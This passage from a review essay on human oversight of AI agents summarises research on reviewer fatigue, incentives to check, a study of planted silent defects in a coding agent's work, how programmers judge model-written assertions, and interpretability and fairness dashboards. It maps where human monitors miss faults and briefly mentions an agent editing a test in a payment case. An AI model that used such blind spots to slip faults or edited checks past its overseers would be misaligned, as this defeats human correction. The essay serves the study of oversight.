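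These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to human data, and says that the main result follows from it. The curve makes a fresh reviewer perfect and doesn't account for breaks. About two-thirds of the 125 actions needed a person to approve or block them, a far larger share than in most queues. The result also depends on the guard's scores tracking risk to some extent. If they didn't, escalating less would not help in this model, since even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five and automatic approval stops none. The simulation gives good reason to think that oversight can become less effective as it expands, but to find where that happens for its own staff, a company would need evidence such as approval rates measured over a working day.

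### Paying for checks that rarely find anything

Even a well-rested reviewer has less reason to look closely when almost everything is fine. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more it costs to pay people enough to motivate them to check it (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

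Suppose an employer can see whether the final output is right but not how carefully a reviewer checked it, and so pays a bonus for each correct output. A careful check takes effort the reviewer values at $1 and catches 80 percent of the AI's errors, while a reviewer who doesn't check catches none. If one output in 10 is wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. That minimum rises to $125 if one output in 100 is wrong, and to $1,250 if one in 1,000 is wrong. The employer also pays the bonus for nearly every output, because nearly all of them are correct whether or not anyone checked.

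Yin and colleagues show that under any simple scheme of this kind, the expected payment grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month, can slow the growth but not stop it. Spot checks on ordinary cases don't solve the problem either, since the AI is nearly always right on those.

The proof assumes that pay never falls below zero. An employer who could fine reviewers for each error they let through would not have to pay the large bonuses, but in the last example the fine would have to be $1,250 to motivate a dollar's worth of effort. Reviewers who could lose their job or reputation for missing a serious error face something like a large fine, and many people take pride in careful work. Bastani and Cachon's argument therefore probably applies best to reviewers whose mistakes are hard to trace to them.

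A decline in checking isn't always a failure of incentives, because each check is worth less to the company too when faults become rarer. In the earlier example, a reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss has enough reason to open the tool while the fault rate is above 2.5 percent. At 0.5 percent, the reviewer would have to bear half of the loss to have enough reason, and at 0.25 percent all of it. Below 0.25 percent, the check isn't worthwhile even for the company. Skipping costs the company money when the rate is between 0.25 and 2.5 percent, because the check is still worthwhile for the company but the reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss has too little reason to do it.

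According to Wharton, companies in this position may delay a better system, do without human checks and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Checking takes less effort when a system is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people then know where to look. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also argues that making inspection faster or easier will improve results. By the cost-benefit test, a view that took 1 minute instead of 6 and revealed as much would be worth opening even for the reviewer who gains only 1.2 minutes.

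Yin and colleagues propose a way round the problem. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a small random share of cases and pays a bonus only to reviewers who correct those answers. These cases are seeded test items, known faults placed in a reviewer's queue to measure or maintain attention. If 2 percent of cases are seeded, a bonus of $62.50 justifies the $1 check, and the employer pays about $1 per case on average however good the AI becomes. The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise the seeded cases, so someone has to invent faults that resemble real ones.

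### Do people cut their effort this way?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. That is sensible if confident predictions are usually right. But participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated the accuracy of their own information, and a purely rational checker would not do that. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people.

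In "Falling Asleep at the Wheel", a field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI that helped recruiters judge résumés. Collins recounts in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and critical. Dell'Acqua argues, much as Bastani and Cachon do, that people have no reason to work hard when the AI is very good. But complacency could also explain the blind agreement, and the time spent per résumé can't show whether recruiters were complacent or had simply judged that the effort wasn't worthwhile.

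The recruiters and fact-checkers made the judgments themselves with an AI's help. AI safety reviewers have a different job, with higher stakes and specialised tools, and may respond less to small time savings.

### Raising the stakes

An employer could test whether incentives are the problem by strengthening them, for example with a bonus for each seeded fault a reviewer catches. Reviewers who know how to use the tool but skip it because they gain too little from using it should start catching more faults almost at once. Those who never learned to use it properly may open it more often and spend longer on each case, but they should catch few additional faults, because a bonus doesn't teach anyone how to write a Petri seed or test a feature label. The experiment therefore has to record how many faults reviewers catch as well as how often they open the tool.

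Higher stakes also give people a reason to learn the tool, which production bias otherwise discourages, so an improvement that appears only after several weeks could come from new skill. If the tool takes 4 hours to learn, new skill can't explain an improvement on the first day.

Reviewers also gain less from opening a tool they lack the skill to use well. In the earlier example, a reviewer who gets only half of the tool's benefit would just break even on a 6-minute look, even if that reviewer bore the company's entire loss. A fully trained reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss would get back only 1.2 of those 6 minutes. On these numbers, training reviewers and making them bear more of the loss could each fail alone but work together, so an experiment should test each separately and then in combination.

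Employers who can't change anyone's pay could instead vary the risk of a fault across cases. A reviewer who weighs whether the tool is worth using should open it more often when that risk is higher. Someone working from habit would open it about as often whatever the risk.

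## Experiments on people checking an AI agent's work

Fu and Gray's account of small rewards implies that people will run quick, familiar checks even when those checks can't reveal the fault. Testing this requires work whose faults are already known. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults in an AI coding agent's work and recorded what 36 people did before accepting it. The participants nearly always checked more than they had to, but still missed most of the faults that gave no warning.

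### Six tasks, four of them faulty

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each had a coding agent write six short functions for jobs such as totalling members' charges or building class rosters. They could read the requirements, edit the code, question the agent and run the code on their own inputs. Before they could submit a function, it had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee that the function met every requirement.

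The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it passed the checks despite a defect. In the last two it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, and between the rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done.

Passing the checks was weak evidence of correctness in this setting. Only a third of the agent's first versions were correct. An equal number had silent faults that the checks missed, and the rest failed visibly, so a version that passed had an even chance of being wrong. Participants did not know these proportions.

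### The refund that disappeared

In the billing task, the agent had to calculate a running total for each member. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges leave it unchanged. The faulty code treated refunds as cancellations, so it didn't subtract them. Only tests that included a refund could have revealed this.

| Test input | Total from correct code | Total from faulty code |
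|---|---|---|
| $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only the last test can show which version is running. Rerunning the example supplied with the task didn't help because both versions produce the same total for it. Asking the agent to "check the code" doesn't direct attention to refunds. The test with a cancelled charge is more thoughtful because it checks a real requirement, but it would not have exposed this fault. A participant could also have found the fault without any test, by reading the lines that deal with refunds.

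### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 of the 72 silent-defect tasks. They used participants' messages, test inputs, code edits and, where needed, video to work out how far each participant got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that failed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the required checks | 71 | 6 had no other check |
| Some further check | 65 | 23 had only generic checks |
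| A check of a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 tested for a different problem |
| Diagnostic evidence | 35 | 5 participants did not see what it meant |
| Recognition of the fault | 30 | 4 participants did not manage to fix it |
| Fault resolved by this route | 26 | |

Participants resolved two more faults in another way, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly. This brought the total resolved to 28 out of 71, or 39 percent.

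In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, mostly because of shallow use. Misreading accounted for only five failures. If everyone who obtained diagnostic evidence had understood it and repaired the code, participants would have resolved 37 faults instead of 28. If everyone had obtained such evidence and succeeded as often as the 35 who did obtain it, they would have resolved about 53. The second figure is probably too high, because the people who found the right test may have been more skilled or had easier faults. But getting the right evidence was clearly a larger problem than using it.

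A usage log could also easily hide this problem. A log that counted any further check would show participants checking 92 percent of these tasks, but they obtained diagnostic evidence in 49 percent. Identifying the diagnostic checks requires knowing the fault and comparing each test with it. The researchers could do this because they had planted the faults. One participant made the comparison unaided. The task was to merge duplicate class tags regardless of capitalisation, and the participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test that requirement, tested it, and saw the code fail.

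The stage counts depend on some judgment. One researcher coded all the messages and a second independently coded about a quarter of them, with 75 percent agreement. Reading is also harder to observe than testing, so the counts may understate how many people looked at the right lines of code and wrongly decided they were fine.

### Confident and wrong

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79 percent) where the silent defect remained. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the fault and 4.12 when they had not, so a manager who relied on staff to speak up when unsure would have had almost no warning.

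Participants were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen of them resolved one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they resolved. Comparing ratings between participants revealed little, because some people give higher ratings than others however thoroughly they check. People seem able to tell when they have checked less than usual, but not whether their usual checking is enough. Even this may overstate their ability, because they gave the ratings afterwards, when having found a defect could have made them feel more thorough.

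Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairs, since people who saw nothing wrong had nothing to fix. More time also did not make a hard fault easy to catch. Participants spent about 6 minutes on the billing task, and 9 out of 12 caught the fault. They spent almost 9 minutes on a task about merging overlapping class bookings, and only 1 out of 12 caught the fault. The code in that task was supposed to merge only overlapping classes, but it also merged two classes when one began at the exact moment the other ended. It gives the right answer when tested with classes that clearly overlap or are hours apart.

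Participants who found the fault spent 62 percent of their time not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. Those who found it may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases during that time. The number of keystrokes per minute did not distinguish the two groups, so counting keystrokes would be a poor way to measure oversight. Eye movements and heart rate, recorded with smart glasses and a watch, did not reliably distinguish them either.

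Programming skill predicted detection. Participants who called themselves beginners resolved 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The beginner and advanced figures are rough because those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which fits the earlier prediction that experience alone does not deepen use. This is weak support, because people rated their own experience and a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate effect.

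### Better checks in the second round

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4 percent). They made at least one further check in about 92 percent of tasks in the first round and 91 percent in the second, but the share of tasks in which checking produced diagnostic evidence rose from 42 to 57 percent. The share in which participants recognised the fault rose from 31 to 54 percent. Participants overlooked the meaning of the diagnostic evidence in 4 of the 15 cases where they had it in the first round, and in 1 of 20 in the second.

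After allowing for differences between tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found clear improvements in recognising and resolving faults. The increase in diagnostic evidence could have been due to chance.

The cause of the improvement is unclear. Seeing the results of their first three solutions may have helped participants, one of whom concluded that the questions might contain a trap and checked more carefully from then on. But a full round of practice with the interface and the kind of task may also have helped, and no comparison group did the second round without seeing results. The three kinds of task also came in the same order in both rounds, so a participant who learned that the second solution had failed might have been more alert to problems in the second task of the next round. Seeing the results did little to change participants' confidence, which stayed high whether or not they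 had found the fault.

### After a visible failure

A visible failure might also make people more wary. Twelve participants encountered a silent defect right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. This happened once in each round, and they resolved 12 of the 24 defects. Six other participants had a task with correct code in between, and they resolved only 1 of 11. One success by the agent may have been enough to restore their trust.

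Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but it depends heavily on the six people in the second group, who had only one success. The other 18 participants had no recent warning, because they met the silent defect before that round's visible failure. They resolved 39 percent, not much less than the first group's 50 percent. Three more successes would have brought the second group to 36 percent, close to the rate for those 18. A larger experiment could find that the effect of a failure fades quickly, or that a failure has very little effect at all.

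### Judging a model's assertions

The participants in that experiment had to think of a test, interpret it and repair the code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied only how well people judge assertions written by a model. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition that a program's result must satisfy and raises an error if it doesn't. Some researchers hope developers can review a model's short assertions instead of its long programs, but this works only if people can recognise a bad assertion.

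In an online experiment, 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged up to ten assertions that language models had written. They rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect assertions (the hit rate, in the terms used for monitors) and 26 percent of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

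The gap was largest for a function that returns the items two lists share, each item once. Participants accepted the correct assertion 92 percent of the time but rejected the incorrect one only 10 percent of the time. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeated items from the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion checks for two and raises an error. Lists without repeats would not reveal the mistake, just as charges without refunds did not reveal the one in the billing task.

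Participants took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. With correct assertions, they took about the same time whether they accepted or rejected them. Participants didn't have to repair anything, so repairs can't explain the extra 26 seconds, though they could explain the extra time in the coding tasks. Participants may still have spent some of that time confirming a suspicion. When ten other programmers thought aloud about similar assertions, they often worked through an example that would fail, but mostly after something else had made them doubt the assertion.

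Explanations in plain English did not help overall, even when they were accurate, although Kaufman and Murali had expected them to. People were less accurate with explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with complete explanations, and more confident than with no explanation. A monitor's summary that omitted the edited test at step 41 of the payment case might mislead a reviewer in the same way, though the experiment did not involve monitors.

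Neither programming experience, Python skill nor familiarity with language models predicted accuracy. The result for skill conflicts with the one from the coding tasks. Skill may matter more when people have to invent a test and repair a program than when they judge a single line. The difference between the small groups of beginners and advanced programmers may also have been partly due to chance. In both experiments, familiarity with AI did not make people noticeably better at catching its mistakes.

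### The effort of checking

People may also settle for a generic check because a specific one is tiring. CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* (2026), a review of the paper of that name by Guangrui Fan and colleagues, describes an experiment with 60 participants and three Python tasks. It compared working without AI with using the same model through suggestions inside the code, a chat window or structured prompts. Because the model was the same, differences between the three AI conditions had to come from the interface.

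AI help lowered participants' workload, sped them up and made their code more correct, but they also had to verify the AI's work. Fan and colleagues measured this verification load with an index that combined several signs of checking, including failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switching. The load varied with the interface and the difficulty of the task, and it partly accounted for the rise in participants' stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

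The index measures how much people had to do, not whether their checks could reveal a fault. Pauses add to verification load in this experiment, while in *Looks Fine to Me* long stretches without typing were associated with success. The two findings are compatible, because careful checking may be both effective and tiring. If so, an interface that reduced the load by removing pauses could also remove some of the thinking that catches faults.

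Fan and colleagues' results give some support to the idea behind Turan's simulation that repeated requests wear a reviewer down. But they can't establish the shape of the simulation's fatigue curve, because the study covered three tasks, mostly in one session with a small follow-up the next day, and a reviewer may work through a queue for months.

People may not notice the effort either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read short Java programs, sometimes with Google's Gemini available to explain them. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. A slower press suggests that the main task leaves less attention to spare.

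Students reacted 11.2 percent more slowly when they had Gemini, but they did not rate their workload higher. They were still about 7 percent slower in the quiz afterward, when they no longer had Gemini. The researchers excluded moments when students were typing, so typing doesn't explain the delay. Students did well on the quiz whether or not they had Gemini earlier, which left little room for it to improve their scores.

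Gemini acted much like an oversight tool here, because it explained code it had not written. If professional reviewers respond as these students did, a tool could take up their attention without their noticing, and a company that asked them whether the tool was tiring would get the wrong answer. But the students were novices, and White and colleagues planted no faults for them to find. The extra effort might have been worthwhile with harder code.

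### From a short task to a reviewer's queue

Laboratory tasks are valuable despite their artificial setting because experimenters who plant a fault know when someone misses it, while an AI company reviewing real transcripts usually doesn't. The experimenters also decided who saw which fault, so they can attribute differences in results between silent and visible faults to the faults themselves. But participants chose their own checks, so the link between good checks and success could partly reflect the ability of the people who chose them.

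The overall detection rate of 39 percent is weak evidence of how often professionals miss faults, because it averages over six particular defects whose individual rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent. The same participants would have scored much higher with six defects like the one in the billing task and much lower with six like the one in the booking task. But checkers need diagnostic evidence whether they are students or professionals, and whichever defects the researchers choose.

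Faults were also far more common in these experiments than in most review queues. Two-thirds of the coding agent's first versions were faulty, as were about half of the assertions. If only 1 assertion in 100 were wrong and programmers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, fewer than 2 in 100 of their rejections would be justified. Their rates would probably change, though, because someone who almost never sees a fault has good reason to reject less often, and would then miss more of the faults that do occur.

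One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks felt unimportant and did not seem worth much effort. Reviewers might check harder if a mistake could harm customers or get them fired. The experiment can't show how much harder, or whether the extra effort would go into better tests or just more of them.

Professional reviewers know their field, but their job is often harder than the one the participants had. The participants checked one short function at a time against a written list of requirements. A reviewer reading a sixty-step transcript has no list of everything the agent should have left alone, and so has to work out what could have gone wrong before choosing a test. Most of the laboratory failures began at this stage, and long transcripts seem likely to make it harder.

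Survey evidence indicates that developers also accept hidden defects outside the laboratory. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1 percent of respondents said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line before running it. The survey can't provide a detection rate either, because a developer who makes this mistake once in a thousand tasks counts towards the 99.1 percent as much as one who makes it every day.

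Checking habits may also change over months in ways that don't show up in a single session. Engineers surveyed twice for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) described moving from writing code to supervising code that AI had written, and by the second survey some described an AI assistant as their first source of information. Over months, a reviewer could learn where a particular agent tends to go wrong and test there first, but could also stop checking because most of the agent's work had been sound.

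## Studies of people using interpretability and fairness dashboards

The programmers who missed silent defects mostly did so because they never ran a check that could reveal the fault. A dashboard could help because it shows evidence about a model even if nobody thinks to look for it. Researchers have tested whether dashboards help people, mostly with data scientists and members of the public, and mostly on models much simpler than a language model.

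### Two charts for data scientists

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model. The model used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had plots from a generalized additive model (GAM), and five had charts from a tool called SHAP.

A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each input:

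score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(education) + *f*₃(weekly hours) + …

Each *f* can be a complicated curve, but it depends on only one input, so software can draw it. The age plot, for example, shows how much the score rises or falls at each age.

Many models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can draw like this. SHAP explains each of their predictions by dividing the credit for it among the inputs. Suppose a model's average score is 20. For one person, knowing only their education would move the score to 50, knowing only their weekly hours would move it to 30, and knowing both moves it to 80. Education adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 40. Weekly hours add 10 or 30, so their credit is 20. The two credits add up to the 60-point difference between the average and this person's score.

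Both charts describe the model rather than the world, so if the data contain an error, the model learns it and the chart may display it accurately, but a person still has to notice that something looks wrong.

### Six planted problems

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six other data scientists about problems they often faced at work, and built six of those problems into the task. They gave participants credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

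| Planted problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | The records dated from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Participants had to suggest improvements from 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
| Badly filled gaps | The value 38 replaced the age of 10 percent of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two inputs both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
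| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours came in four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" counted as different jobs | 1 of 11 |

Participants could notice the two most obvious problems with little help from the charts. They were asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, which common sense was enough to doubt. Most also recognised that 20 cases were too few to work from. The other four problems required them to question something in the data or a chart, and they did so in only 11 of 44 opportunities.

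The filled-in ages produced a spike at 38 on the GAM plot. One participant saw the spike, read it correctly and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant had opened the tool and looked in the right place, so a usage log would have recorded a success. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several said they trusted the tools because they were popular or publicly available.

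Two participants relied on the tools too little rather than too much, in the researchers' judgment. One couldn't tell how SHAP calculated its values and decided that it showed little they couldn't work out alone. That may have been a sensible decision for someone who couldn't read the chart, even if others would have found it helpful.

### Charts with the labels switched

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them nonsensical charts, with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real ones, so they noticed something was wrong. But they rated the model just as ready for use, and few people in any group voiced a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. About two-thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready to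 deploy.

Most participants did not understand the charts they were shown. Kaur and colleagues asked them what the score axis on each chart represented. Only 5.6 percent could explain it accurately for a chart of a single prediction, and only 1.9 percent could for the other two kinds of chart. About half showed no understanding at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions.

People with GAM plots answered more questions about the charts correctly than people with SHAP, and found the work less demanding. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were warier of deploying the model. But people in the survey saw finished charts and could not explore the data, which may have made superficial answers more likely. Every participant in both parts of the research had a tool, so the results can't show whether they would have done better or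 worse without one.

### Practitioners who did better without the tools

A later experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), added the missing comparison. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data and recruited 119 people with an average of 40 months' experience in machine learning. Participants answered five questions about a model of the same census data. They worked in five groups. One had no interpretability tool, two had static charts (GAM or SHAP), and two had interactive tools (Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool).

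Each question had five possible answers, some designed to catch people who looked quickly. One question showed the contributions to a single prediction and asked what the model had predicted. The right answer was an income above $50,000, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones, but a large negative bar made a low income look like the obvious answer. Another wrong option relied on a common assumption, predicting a low income because the person had never married.

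| Group | People | Minutes for five questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1 to 7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | 19.7 | 59.2% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44.2% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42.4% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 40.9% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 41.7% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

In a study by Kaur and colleagues, people with static charts spent roughly a fifth as long on the questions as people with no tool, and their answers were less accurate. On average, they got about two of the five questions right, compared with three for people without a tool. Kaur and colleagues report this as 17 percent less accurate, but the difference is in percentage points.

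Differences between the groups explained 13 percent of the variation in time, 12 percent in accuracy, and 34 percent in both mental effort and hints. The researchers call all of these effects large, but those for time and accuracy fall below the 14 percent threshold they cite. Times also varied widely within the group that had no tool, with a standard deviation of more than 17 minutes.

Random guessing would have given an accuracy of 40 percent, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct. One could be reached by careful reasoning and the other by a shortcut that happened to work. All four groups with tools scored within about four points of 40 percent, so they may have learned almost nothing from the charts relevant to these questions.

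Some participants may have just clicked through, since they spent less than a minute on each question and received a $25 gift card however well they did. But people without a tool received the same card and took far longer. A demanding task can make the least patient participants quit, leaving a more diligent group. The researchers added hints to prevent this, and the groups were about the same size at the end, but dropout could still explain part of the gap.

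### What the comparison group had instead

The group without a tool still had hints, including code for ranking the inputs and a link to software that explains single predictions. For the question about one person's income, the hint contained a chart like the one the other groups saw immediately. The group without a tool also read documentation and wrote code far more often than the others. The experiment therefore compares people who received finished explanations with people who had to do some work to get them, and doesn't show that explanations are useless.

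The hints alone probably don't explain why the group without a tool gave better answers. People with the interactive tools used slightly more hints and still scored about 18 points lower. Kaur and colleagues think a moderate amount of work kept people engaged enough to examine the results carefully. They did not test this separately, for example by making people write a few lines of code before showing them a finished SHAP chart.

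### Interactive tools and experience

Kaur and colleagues had expected interactive tools to encourage slower, more careful thinking. With Google's tool, for instance, a user can change someone's age or education and see whether the prediction changes. This is close to a diagnostic test because the user sees how the model responds, not just a chart summarising it.

People with the interactive tools were no more accurate than people with static charts and did not spend detectably longer on the questions, but they reported more mental effort. One participant complained about "a ton of colors + words + toggles" and found the tool too burdensome to get anything out of it. Both groups seem to have satisficed, people with static charts because the charts looked so clear that they saw no need to go further, and people with interactive tools because the tools were so tiring that they gave up. The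 result comes from brief use of two crowded products, and a simpler interactive tool might do better.

Neither years of machine learning experience nor familiarity with interpretability tools predicted whether people satisficed. People who had spent more hours with such tools were less likely to choose the visually obvious wrong answer, but the statistical model explained only about 9 percent of the variation. These results only weakly support the earlier prediction that practice alone doesn't deepen use, because the researchers did not follow anyone over time.

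More accurate participants tended to be less confident in their answers and more inclined to expect errors in the data, though both relationships were weak. In the 2020 survey, however, confident people read the charts more accurately. The two surveys measured different skills, since some of the 2020 questions were simple, such as naming the third most important input. People may be able to tell whether they can read a chart but not whether they have understood the model.

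### Finding the worst-off group

A dashboard can also be designed to show the answer clearly. For *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FairAware, a dashboard for people without technical training. It assesses an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They generated records for 10,000 imaginary candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they knew which groups the algorithm treated worst.

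FairAware combines four measures of fairness into one score. Suppose the algorithm suggests a vacancy to 30 percent of older candidates, 45 percent of all candidates and 50 percent of the group that gets the suggestion most often. "Group balance" compares 30 percent with 45 percent. "Impact ratio" divides 30 by 50 to get 0.6, which is below 0.8, the level below which people typically suspect discrimination. The other two measures check whether similar candidates get the same suggestions, and whether a suggestion would change if only the candidate's gender or another sensitive attribute changed. Users can decide how much weight each measure gets.

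The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. They chose an attribute, such as gender, and named the group that faced the most bias. Forty-two of the 70 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, mostly by writing "gender" instead of "female", and 14 answered incorrectly.

The researchers also tested whether participants understood the scores, asking what the measures meant and how changes would affect them. The median test result was 39.6 percent before people used the dashboard and 43.2 percent afterwards. Neither this test nor people's own sense of understanding predicted who would find the worst-off group. Time on the task was the only significant predictor in the main analysis, though successful participants were also somewhat younger. HR employees did no better than job seekers.

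How well people thought they understood correlated only weakly with their test results (0.26). It was more strongly related to their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51), and people who felt overloaded thought they understood less. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that a user can identify the worst-off group without knowing what the scores measure or why the group does badly. Such a user might be able to flag a problem but could easily make mistakes when choosing between measures or proposing a remedy.

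The researchers had built a separate page to help participants find possible causes of bias by showing how the candidates' attributes related to one another. One task asked which other attributes might have contributed to the bias participants had found, but only 10 of the 70 used the page for it. Seven people called the page the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for the task it was meant for. People's reports of what helped them therefore didn't reliably reflect what they had done.

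The link between time and success suggests, but doesn't prove, that people can get more from a dashboard by spending longer with it. Verheyden and colleagues did not assign anyone to work longer, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. No group did the task without FairAware, the answers had no consequences, and real data might be messier.

### What newcomers see in a language model's layers

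Dashboards for language models present a harder problem, because the model's internal states have no natural units such as age or income. The logit lens is one way to make these states readable. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's state into a score for every possible next word or word fragment. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. For the text "The Colosseum is in the city of", the highest-scoring word may be unrelated in early layers and "Rome" in later ones.

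The result only approximates what the model is doing. Later layers can overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may use information that never appears among the top words. As with the feature labels described earlier, an interesting word in the grid is a reason to run another test.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine learning research, applied the logit lens to their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student explored gender stereotypes with a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several of the model's internal states before the final layer output "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

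The student did not know how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends" from this. The list could have prompted the word because of a stereotype, because "steward" and "pilot" often appear together, or because of a quirk of that wording. Telling these explanations apart requires many variations of the prompt and a way to compare the results. Another student did generate variations, but produced more graphs than they could look at. Lincroft and colleagues concluded that the students struggled more with designing experiments than with the technique.

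Several students also wanted to change the model's internal state and see what happened. Activation patching does this. A researcher runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, copies one internal state, and inserts it while the model processes the sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied state was enough to cause the change in that case. This is stronger evidence than a word in the grid, but one successful patch doesn't show that the same state matters for other sentences.

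The students who had been most confident before the session, however, felt less able to explain how language models work after it. Others said their trust in the logit lens came from talking to the instructors rather than from its results. The students had an instructor to explain what had gone wrong, which a reviewer alone with a dashboard might not have. The study also had only thirteen volunteers from one discipline, so it can't show how common these reactions would be.

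Lincroft and colleagues then built PatchLens, a website where beginners can use both techniques, and compared it with an existing teaching tool, Transformer Explainer. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. PatchLens users also found their tool less mentally demanding. But they correctly answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions about language models, compared with 8.7 for the other group, though this difference could have been due to chance. The two groups rated their own understanding about equally. More exploration did not clearly lead to better understanding, so a company that judged PatchLens by how much people did with it would have thought too highly of it.

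### Nobody has tested the reviewers

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used a task somewhat closer to safety work. Members of the public designed an emotional-support chatbot by writing its instructions. One version of the website used the model's activations to predict traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), and showed them on a circular chart. Participants' own estimates differed from the internal scores on 11 of 15 traits, so the chart gave them information they lacked. People who had the chart trusted the chatbot more, but they revised their designs in much the same way as people without it.

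Higher trust in the chatbot may be justified, but a safety tool that increases trust without changing what people do has not obviously made anything safer. Karny and colleagues also measured participants against the model's internal scores, which are only predictions of how the chatbot will behave.

No published experiment appears to have given professional safety reviewers a feature dashboard for a language model and counted the faults they caught with and without it. Lincroft and colleagues write that almost all evidence on how people read interpretability results comes from methods that don't examine a model's internal mechanisms. Huang and colleagues found that most of these interfaces serve expert auditors. These auditors are therefore largely missing from the evidence about how people use the interfaces.

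Reviewers should know their systems better than the people in these studies did, use the tools for longer and have more reason to care about the result. But their tools may be more misleading. A GAM plot shows exactly how its model uses an input, whereas a feature labelled "concealment" may actually track a stock phrase. If data scientists accept a strange spike in an accurate chart, reviewers may well accept a false label that sounds sensible.

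### Shallow use or false confidence?

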